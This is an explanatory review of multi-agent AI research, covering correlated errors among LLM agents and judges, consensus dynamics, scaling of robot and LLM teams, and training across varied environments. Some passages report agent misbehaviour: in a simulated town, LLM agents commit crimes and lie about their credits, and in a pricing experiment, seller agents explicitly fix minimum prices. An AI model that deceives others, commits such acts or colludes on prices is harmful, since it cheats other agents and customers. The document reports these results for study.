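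Judging by the participant counts, each share was tested with only one group. People in a group influence each other, so 24 participants provide much less evidence than 24 independent observations would, and the high values at 12.5% and 75% could partly be luck. The dip has better support, because Chen and colleagues ran two more groups with eight agents, one with prompts to copy partners' wording and one with prompts to keep their own, and neither did significantly better than the original group. But the position of the dip depends on the model. With eight agents running a smaller model from the same family, consensus was 0.73. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent descriptions, which gave people less to converge on.

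An agent's own behavior can also change in a mixed population. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten LLM agents. The agents had over 120 tools, could vote on new rules, and died if they ran out of energy or the others voted them out. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the tools made them possible. Four towns used one model each. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT agents.

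| Model | Survivors out of 10, own town | Actions that were crimes, own town | Actions that were crimes, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Only three agents survived in the mixed town, but the three Gemini and two Claude agents would all have survived if each model's agents had fared as they did in a town of their own. The Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in the all-Grok town.

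Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The Grok result is the best evidence for it, although the all-Grok town died out within four days, so its crime rate comes from a short and unusually violent period. The evidence that well-behaved agents behave worse among badly behaved ones is much weaker, consisting mostly of three crimes, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions by Claude agents. The change for Gemini is also hard to interpret, because the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much wider spread than the difference between the two towns.

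The all-Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and said it had none when its account showed otherwise. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed lies came from a Claude agent. These figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs ended in similar ways but with different numbers. They chose the models for their low cost, so the table does not rank the companies' best systems.

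### The effective number of independent agents

The foggy-day problem has a simple formula. Suppose each of $N$ agents produces a number $X_i$, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Each number has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents' numbers have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

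The average of $M$ independent agents has variance $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal and solving for $M$ gives the effective number of independent agents,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, from Kish's 1965 textbook, because people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. If $\rho=0.2$, ten agents count as about 3.6 independent agents, and a hundred count as about 4.8. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so in this case it never exceeds 5.

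Correlation between agents affects totals as much as averages. Suppose each of 100 agents requests a shared resource half the time, and the resource can serve 60 requests at once. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of demand is 5, and demand exceeds 60 about 2% of the time. With $\rho=0.2$, the standard deviation is 23, and demand exceeds 60 about a third of the time. Mean demand is 50 in both cases, so a test that measured only the mean would find no difference.

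The formula describes only the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, and it replaces all the pairwise correlations with one number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows that when a small group of agents shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### How alike different models are

Models that grade other models' answers are convenient for measuring $\rho$ because researchers can check every grade against a trusted label. Hossain and colleagues made ten such judges from five small open models with two prompts each, and had them pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

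Hossain and colleagues found that the best models from different companies made fewer errors than the small models but had more of those errors in common. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar results for nine mostly older models from seven families. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges, and adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some correlation is unavoidable because all judges make more mistakes on hard questions, but this explains little of it. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty,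 the correlation fell to 0.06. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

A panel of more independent models is not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, still slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

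#### The Ringelmann law

These judges never saw each other's answers. Agents that talk can become more alike, and $\rho$ may also change with the size of the group. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this by writing the correlation as $\rho_N=cN^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}.$$

Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that each person pulls less hard in a larger group. If $\beta=0$, the correlation is the same at every size and the effective number can't exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only as fast as $N^\beta/c$. It grows in proportion to $N$ only if $\beta$ is at least 1.

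Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the copies debated, each copy read all the others' answers and revised its own. In these debates $\beta$ was close to 0, and thirty agents counted as about 1.2 agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on math word problems. On the math problems, when each agent could reread only its own answer before revising it, $\beta$ was about 0.25 and thirty agents counted as about 6.

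In their model of debate, a dissenting agent adopts the majority answer with probability $\alpha$ for each peer it sees holding that answer. If agreement starts at $\rho^{(0)}$, then after $\tau$ rounds with $k$ peers it is roughly

$$1-(1-\rho^{(0)})(1-\alpha)^{k\tau}.$$

Two peers for three rounds should therefore have about the same effect as one peer for six rounds. On the math problems, teams of ten ended with agreement between 0.56 and 0.61 under both arrangements.

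These figures measure how varied the answers are, so a low effective number is not always a fault. Thirty agents that all know the right answer would count as one. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often agents were right or wrong together, and by that measure the effective number had an upper limit in every condition, with or without debate.

#### Mixing models

Mixing models raised the ceiling more reliably than the other changes did. In teams made up equally of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, $c$ fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on one of the multiple-choice sets, raising the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9. On the math problems, $c$ fell from 0.57 to 0.35 and the ceiling rose from 1.8 to 2.9. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found that $\beta$ stayed near 0, so the effective size of a large mixed team is still very small.

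*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of diversity on seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents that voted on an answer were right 65.3% of the time. It took eight agents to match this when they shared a model but had different personas in their prompts, and four when they had different models and the same prompt. Two agents with different models and different personas scored 67.7%. Varying the prompts of one model therefore helps, but less than varying the model, which matters for developers who want a diverse pool of training partners at low cost.

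The comparison of two mixed agents with sixteen identical ones probably overstates the benefit of diversity somewhat, because the score for identical agents is an average over three models, and a mixed team can score higher just by including the best of them. In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

Yang and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity that needs no correct answers. They turn each agent's output into a vector and compute the similarity of every pair. They then scale the matrix of similarities so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ sum to 1, and define

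$$K^*=2^{-\sum_j\lambda_j\log_2\lambda_j}.$$

$K^*$ is 1 if all outputs point in the same direction and $N$ if they are all unrelated. Varied wording can raise it even when the reasoning is not varied. On a set of science questions, personas raised $K^*$ from 1.20 to 1.35 and different models raised it only to 1.25, yet among voting teams the different models improved accuracy by 2.5 points and the personas by 0.2. Yang and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the results for frontier judges suggest that teams of stronger models may be less diverse.

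### Copies that act alike

Agents running the same model also often make similar choices in tasks that don't involve voting. In an experiment by Anthropic, thirty agents running the same model started at the same moment to build a game together. Each had to name a branch, which is a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of pairs of agents therefore picked the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other but still chose similar projects and ran into similar failures.

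Agents that all make the same demands on a shared resource can shut it down. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if its rivals ask less often, but it fails when every agent does it.

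When agents are identical, the outcome depends heavily on the disposition they share. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), groups whose agents all had the same personality prompt overloaded a shared resource between 25% and 89% of the time, depending on the prompt. Cautious agents did best, while optimists and trend-followers did far worse than agents choosing at random.

Mixing different models does not always prevent overloads. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents based on very small language models competed for between one and six places. When there were places for fewer than half of the agents, a mix of models that learned from experience caused more overloads than simple agents that tossed a weighted coin, and identical models that learned caused the most. When there were places for more than half, the mix of learning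 models almost never caused an overload.

On this basis, Johnson recommends "identical cheap firmware" when a resource is scarce. This is risky because the coin-tossers did well by being independent rather than by being identical. Johnson had also set the coins' probability to the exact share of places available, which the other agents never saw. Identical firmware that reacts to a shared signal would be more like the identical learners, which had the most overloads.

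Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation. The correlation of 0.56 between three companies' models supports this, at least for errors in judgment. How much different contexts reduce this similarity is less clear, because thirty agents with different histories may still respond identically to the same outage or price change.

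### Correlated choice and collusion

Agents can act alike without having agreed to. The agents that flooded the job queue made correlated choices. Each responded to the same situation in the same way, and all of them were worse off as a result. In collusion, each agent's action depends on what the others do or promise, and the group gains at someone else's expense.

Anthropic's pricing experiment includes a clear case of collusion. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down toward cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3.

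Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices alone does not establish collusion, since a shop that matches a rival's discount is competing. The sellers might also have set the same price because they ran the same model and had the same costs.

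An experimenter could test whether sellers are colluding, competing or reasoning alike from the same costs by forcing one of them to cut its price. If the others had only reasoned alike, their prices would not change. Competitors would lower their prices too and keep them low. Colluding sellers would typically punish the cut for a while and then return to the high price. Collusion and similar reasoning can be harder to tell apart when the sellers are copies of one model, because an agent that expects the others to reason as it does may keep its price high without any signal from them.

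The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Random delays or a limit on requests per agent would have relieved the job queue, because those agents were not trying to crowd each other out, but neither measure would stop sellers from keeping prices high. For failures like the job queue's, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules. However, the sellers also had a place to agree on rules, and they used it to fix their prices.

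## More agents than in training

A system can pass its tests with ten agents and fail with a thousand, even if the kinds of agents and the environment stay the same. In the notation of the deployment gap, $N$ changes while $\mu$ and $m$ do not. More agents put more load on shared resources and interfere with one another more often. Past a certain size, the group as a whole can also start to behave differently.

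### Crowding and interactions

Crowding often sets in with little warning. Suppose each agent sends a request to a help desk once every 10 minutes, and the desk can handle 10 requests a minute. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random, the average time from question to answer is $1/(c-\lambda)$, where $c$ is the desk's capacity and $\lambda$ is the rate of requests. With 80 agents, $\lambda$ is 8 and an answer takes half a minute, so a trial of that size would not reveal a problem. With 95 agents an answer takes 2 minutes, and with 99 it takes 10. With 120 agents there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by two requests every minute.

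The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A group of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 agents form 6 pairs, 18 form 153, and 80 form 3,160. If every pair has the same small chance of a conflict, doubling the number of agents leads to about four times as many conflicts. But this assumes that every agent can interact with every other agent. If a city doubles its roads along with its cars, each driver meets about as many cars per mile as before and may not notice the growth.

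### The mean-field approximation

Large groups also make the transition rule $P_i$ hard to compute, because it sums over everything the others might do. With five possible moves, 17 co-players have about 760 billion joint actions. The mean-field approximation replaces the many other agents with their average effect:

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i)\approx P(s'|s,a_i,\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the others' actions. A driver choosing between two routes then reacts to the share of cars on each route, and it does not matter which cars they are.

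The approximation improves with $N$ because individual deviations tend to cancel. If each driver independently takes the first route with probability $p$, the share who take it typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=0.5$, that is 5 percentage points with 100 drivers and half a point with 10,000. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. If the drivers' choices are correlated, as those of identical models tend to be, it shrinks much more slowly or stops shrinking.

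According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), whether the approximation holds depends mainly on what each agent perceives. It works if all agents react to the same population-wide quantity, such as an inflation rate, but can fail if they react to something narrower. Suppose drivers get their traffic reports from five apps, and each app's estimate is typically off by 10 points. Errors cancel only between apps, which leaves an error of about 4.5 points ($10/\sqrt5$) however many drivers there are. If drivers react only to the cars around them, the error depends on who is near whom and may not fall as $N$ grows. In Itkin's simulated epidemics, the approximation was accurate when anyone could infect anyone else, but it failed near the outbreak threshold when the disease spread through a real network of Facebook friends.

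The approximation can also fail when agents respond nonlinearly to a signal and misread it in different ways. Suppose a driver who perceives congestion $g$ leaves the highway with probability $g^2$. True congestion is 0.5, but half the drivers perceive 0.3 and the other half perceive 0.7. Their perceptions are correct on average, but 29% of them leave instead of the 25% that the approximation predicts. Adding more drivers would not eliminate this difference.

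Itkin measured this curvature in an LLM, DeepSeek, which made decisions for simulated households. The large populations consisted of simple models fitted to those decisions. Spending responded to the economy almost linearly, so by Itkin's formula its error should keep falling up to about 25,000 households. The response of the decision whether to work was strongly curved, so its error should stop falling at about 29 households. The measured error was indeed flat, at 0.018, from 100 to 3,200 households.

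### How a group stops agreeing

Even when the mean-field approximation is accurate, a small change in the agents can change the average a lot. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied this with LLM agents that choose between two options with meaningless names. At each step, one random agent sees a list of all the others' current choices and chooses again. It has no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

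Let $m$ be the number of agents that favor the first option minus the number that favor the second, divided by $N$. An even split gives $m=0$, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta m)+1\big].$$

The number $\beta$, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta=0$ the agent picks either side with equal probability, and at a very high $\beta$ it nearly always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

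If every agent chooses this way, the expected new value of $m$ is $2P(m)-1$, or $\tanh(\beta m)$. The group settles where the new value equals the old one:

$$m=\tanh(\beta m).$$

An even split, $m=0$, always satisfies this equation, and at $\beta=0.9$ it is the only solution. A group that starts at $m=0.5$ moves to 0.42, then 0.36, and eventually back to an even split. At $\beta=1.5$, a slight majority grows from $m=0.10$ to 0.15 to 0.22 and settles at about 0.86, with 93% of agents on one side. The change happens at $\beta=1$ and is steep. At $\beta=1.1$, three quarters of the agents already end up on the same side.

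Full agreement requires a stronger majority force, and how strong depends on $N$. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent picks the unpopular option with probability $1-P(1)$, which is about $e^{-2\beta}$. At any time, about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ agents will be dissenting. That number drops below one when

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N,$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. At $\beta=1.5$ it allows groups of about 20. Twenty such agents would soon all agree, and two hundred with exactly the same tendencies would practically never do so. Below the threshold size, the time to reach agreement grows with the logarithm of $N$. Above it, the time grows exponentially.

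For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the $N$ at which the falling $\beta$ meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. These models are all from 2024, and the critical size rose steeply with a model's general ability, so current models probably have a higher critical size or none that matters in practice.

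One simulation started with 150 Llama 3 agents and split any group that failed to agree. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to be stable, and one group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

Losing agreement is a failure if the agents need a common file format, but it could prevent harm if they are trading the same stock. In an interview for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warned that conformity alone can lead groups of individually aligned agents into harmful collective states. The experiment had no right answer and no consequences, and De Marzo said it does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

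#### Reading a weak majority

Itkin argues that $\beta$ falls in larger groups because agents get worse at recognizing a weak majority in a long list. All the models Itkin tested recognized a strong majority, with 75% on one side, at every group size. Only their response to weak majorities declined. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the two totals along with the list, its $\beta$ stopped falling as groups grew, and the critical size disappeared.

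The experiment shows that the limit comes from how the agents get their information, and that a developer could remove it by adding one sentence. The agents may still be able to read the list. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list got longer. De Marzo and colleagues also found little difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. GPT-4o could apparently find the weak majority when asked to, but did not reliably do so when asked which option it wanted to support.

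The two works also use different thresholds. Itkin's critical size is the size at which $\beta$ falls below 1 and the group no longer has a lasting majority, so it is larger than the size at which full agreement ends.

| Model | Full agreement up to about (De Marzo and colleagues) | Lasting majority up to about (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 30 (version 3) | 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 900 |
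| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |

Itkin gives De Marzo and colleagues' figure for Llama 3 as about 50, but they report about 30. "No limit" can be misleading for DeepSeek, whose $\beta$ stayed near 1.9 at every size. That value keeps about 97% of agents on one side but allows full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly.

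### Learned policies with more robots

Robots that learn to get past each other are good for testing a change in $N$, because an experimenter can add robots without changing anything else. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) trained simulated warehouse robots in groups of four. Each robot knew its own position and goal and saw the 25 grid cells around it. A run succeeded only if all the robots were on their goals at the same time within 100 steps.

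With four robots, the best policies succeeded in 96% of runs on one layout and 97% on another. Success stayed high up to eight robots and then declined, and with eighteen robots the policies failed completely on both layouts. (Two conventional planning algorithms, with a minute to plan each run, failed even earlier, one by nine robots and the other by fourteen.)

The all-or-nothing measure explains a small part of this. If robots failed independently and four succeeded together 96% of the time, eighteen would do so 83% of the time ($0.96^{18/4}$). The rest of the drop comes from the robots' effects on each other. The layout stayed the same size, so eighteen robots were 4.5 times as dense as four, and their small windows must often have shown crowds that hardly ever formed in training. A robot that had reached its goal could also block an aisle while it waited for the others.

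#### From 140 robots to 16,000

The policies in Choe (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, were trained on small maps with at most 140 robots. With 10,000 robots on six large maps not used in training, they came within about 1% of the best competing method on three maps and beat it on the other three. They also outperformed the competing methods on one of these maps with 16,000 robots.

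At each step, one network takes the whole map as input and gives every cell a score for waiting there and for moving in each direction. Each robot combines the scores near it with the shortest path to its goal. An allocation step then repeatedly makes small adjustments so that fewer robots claim the same cell. The network applies the same small filters everywhere, so on a larger map it just applies them in more places.

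The robots' surroundings also changed much less than their number did. In training, robots occupied between 17% and 34% of the free cells. On the map for 16,000 robots, they occupied 31% of the 52,090 free cells, so each robot's surroundings looked much like those in training. Müller's robots had a similarly local view, but it became more crowded as their number rose.

Choe also used a more lenient measure of success than Müller. Robots got a new goal as soon as they reached one, and the score was the total number of goals reached per step. On a map of Berlin, 0.6% of the 10,000 robots reached no goal in 2,500 steps. This hardly affects the score, but any run with such a robot would be a failure by Müller's measure.

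The policy broke down at 20,000 robots, which occupied 38% of the free cells, a larger share than in any of its training maps. They reached 32.6 goals per step, compared with 47.5 for 10,000 robots on the same map. To find out why, Choe linked robots that were competing for the same cells. The largest linked group averaged about 4 robots in training and 33 with 16,000 robots, but 3,641 with 20,000.

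Choe attributes the loss to the allocation step, which makes a fixed number of adjustments, too few to settle claims across a group that spans much of the map. Making sixteen times as many adjustments raised the score to 42.0. Letting blocked robots choose again raised it to 54.1, though scores ranged from 40.0 to 67.5 across training runs. So the explanation is probably right, but some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar density itself.

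A policy can fail to transfer to more agents even if its network reads the whole map. Choe also tested RAILGUN, an earlier policy with a similar network, whose developers had reported results with up to 256 robots. With 10,000 robots, it reached at most 0.01 goals per step. RAILGUN identifies each robot by a number and each goal by its distance in steps, and on large maps both far exceed the values it trained on. When Choe rescaled them to the training range, the policy reached between 1.2 and 5.6 goals per step, still far behind.

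#### Limiting what each agent sees

A simpler way to keep inputs familiar is to limit how many other agents each agent observes. In Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated drones collect data from sensors on the ground. The drones trained in teams of one to eight, and each received the positions of at most its seven nearest teammates. The same policy worked with up to 20 drones, and the average mission time fell from 24.6 seconds with eight drones to 15.5 seconds with 20.

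An ordinary network with the same limited view also transferred to larger teams, so the limited view seems to matter more than the network's design. However, the task made this transfer easy. The drones' reward did not penalize them for getting in each other's way, so an extra drone mostly helped.

Lamenza and colleagues also tested smaller teams. They trained one policy only in teams of five and another in teams of varying size, then made drones fail mid-mission. The fixed-size policy succeeded much less often as failures became more frequent. The varying-size policy kept working, although no drones failed during its training. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is suggestive at best.

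### Teams of language-model agents

LLM agents can read a description of a team of any size, so a larger team does not give them inputs in the wrong form, but they still have to coordinate their work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 Claude agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic counted how many pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, each team merged.

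The share of pull requests that were merged fell as teams grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Neither assigning roles nor making one agent the chief executive made much difference.

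Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes even in large teams, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together, with the typical agent writing nearly everything in its own files. This resembles the drones' limited view, since 80 agents that keep to their own files have conflicts between few of the 3,160 possible pairs. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while its agents also shared a lot of code. However, the share of merged changes is a poor measure of the product's quality, and all the games were bad.

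Larger teams have less trouble with work that divides cleanly. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum for sharing what they learned. The agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, 266 in total. Separate agents, each assigned to its own part of the code, found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the flaws the team found were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned, and for the rest the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods.

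#### People and models in groups of 2 to 17

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and LLMs playing the same game, which helps show whether this difficulty is peculiar to LLMs. Each player secretly picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players learn how far the sum was from the target, but not what the others picked.

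The game gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose the sum is 20 below the target and each player corrects half of the error every round. Two players hit the target in the first round. Three overshoot by 10 and then get closer each round. Four overshoot by 20 and then alternate between 20 too low and 20 too high, while five end up further away every round. Players therefore have to correct a smaller fraction of the error in larger groups.

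These are the average numbers of rounds to a solution when models reasoned before answering, with unsolved games counted as 15:

| Group size | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Both people and models did worse in larger groups, and the best model's performance was close to that of people at every group size. When players learned only whether the sum was too high or too low, DeepSeek took fewer rounds than people in the smallest groups (6.7 versus 9.3). None of these models is recent, and only four sessions had ten or more players.

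Groups of people corrected about 77% of the error in each round on average, while groups of models corrected about 139%. Correcting by 139% overshoots the target but still brings the sum closer every time, so it can't be the whole explanation. The models also kept changing their numbers as the group approached the target, which people did much less. In the largest groups, 19% of people never changed their number during a game, compared with 4% in the smallest, which in effect left the corrections to a smaller group. No model kept the same number for a whole game in any condition. Maini and colleagues got a small model to keep its number more often by training it further.

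### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many asked for confirmation at around the same time, which created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

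The outage had the same effect on the help desk as a larger fleet would have, because more vehicles needed help at the same moment. A test with one vehicle at one dark signal would probably have gone well, because the remote staff would have answered at once.

The backlog may not be the only cause. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car that has lost its connection looks the same from the street as one waiting for an answer. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school. Staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

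Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The company later began updating its vehicles to give them more information about regional outages, which should reduce the number of requests in the next power outage. The update would help less in an earthquake, flood or fire, which Axios warned could also leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the street.

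## Environments that differ from the training environment

Environment heterogeneity means differences between sites in layout, rules, tools, sensors or tasks, while the other agents stay the same. In the notation of the deployment gap, $m$ changes but $N$ and $\mu$ do not. For example, a company might install its usual fleet of robots in a second warehouse with narrower aisles and chargers at the opposite end.

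A new environment can also change what the other agents do, even if their policies are fixed. For example, an oncoming driver who always keeps right on a plain road might pull into a passing bay on the left. A learned agent trained only on plain roads would then meet behavior that never occurred in its training.

### How a policy stores a route

Suppose an agent learns Overcooked in a single kitchen, where the pot is always in the third cell from the left. It could learn to carry onions to the pot or to carry them to the third cell. Both rules earn the same reward in every training episode, so the reward doesn't favor the first. In a kitchen with the pot somewhere else, an agent that learned the second rule would still carry onions to the third cell, where there is no pot.

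A division of labor can depend on the layout in the same way. If the onions are always on the left and the plates on the right, two agents may learn that the one on the left cooks and the other serves. When the onions and plates switch places, each agent looks for things that are now on its partner's side.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents trained in a single kitchen perform in others. They trained some agents with fictitious co-play, which uses a pool of varied partners, and others with E3T, a self-play method in which the partner acts partly at random. They then tested the agents in 100 new kitchens with the same recipe and the same kinds of equipment. Agents trained with either method scored zero in every new kitchen, so practice with varied partners had not taught them to make soup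 outside the kitchen they trained in.

### Varied layouts and new partners

The remedy that Jha and colleagues propose, cross-environment cooperation, is ordinary self-play in an environment that changes every episode. If $S(\pi,\pi';m)$ is the score of two policies in environment $m$, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M}\,S(\pi,\pi;m),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a distribution over environments. Fictitious co-play does the opposite, varying the second policy and keeping $m$ fixed.

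Cross-environment training was first tested in a small game with two players and two green squares on an open grid. Each step subtracts a point, and the players earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, the squares are equally far from both players, so agents trained by self-play learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". The cross-environment agents trained with random starting positions and randomly placed green squares, and never saw the fixed version during training.

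The cross-environment agents scored 0.931 out of 1 in the fixed version when paired with partners from other training runs. A player who responded perfectly to any partner would score 0.955, because reaching a square takes three steps. Self-play agents did badly with such partners even though they had trained on this version. Agents trained with fictitious co-play did better in the fixed version but failed once the squares moved.

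Varying the environment also helped agents work with new partners, probably because a rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares might be anywhere, so self-play has fewer arbitrary rules to settle on. Agents without memory never reached a positive score in training, perhaps because they could not keep track of what their partner was doing.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random, and checks that the agents can reach what they need. The five standard kitchens themselves were left for testing. Cross-environment agents did better there with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained in those very kitchens. (The test kitchens were new only in part, since their walls had appeared in training.)

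Eighty people then played in the two hardest standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with them than fictitious co-play did but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People still rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of a partner's way is a general norm, useful in any kitchen. Adapting to a partner can also lower the score, because the agent will carry out a person's plan even when it is poor.

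### Varying partners and layouts together

Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by using E3T's partly random partners in changing kitchens. The score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that so much variation needed a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a follow-up to this work, made the combination succeed by training in two stages. In the first stage, several agents each learn by self-play across generated environments. Six of these agents, each saved early, midway and late in training, form a pool of 18 partners. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these frozen partners, also across generated environments. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

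The follow-up's first test is a foraging game with two goals, in which both players must stand on the same one. The test covers every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal locations. Every method did well when partners and locations were both familiar. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the locations were new. Cross-environment agents handled new locations but scored lower with new partners. When partners and locations were both new, cross-environment agents scored about half as much as the two-stage agents.

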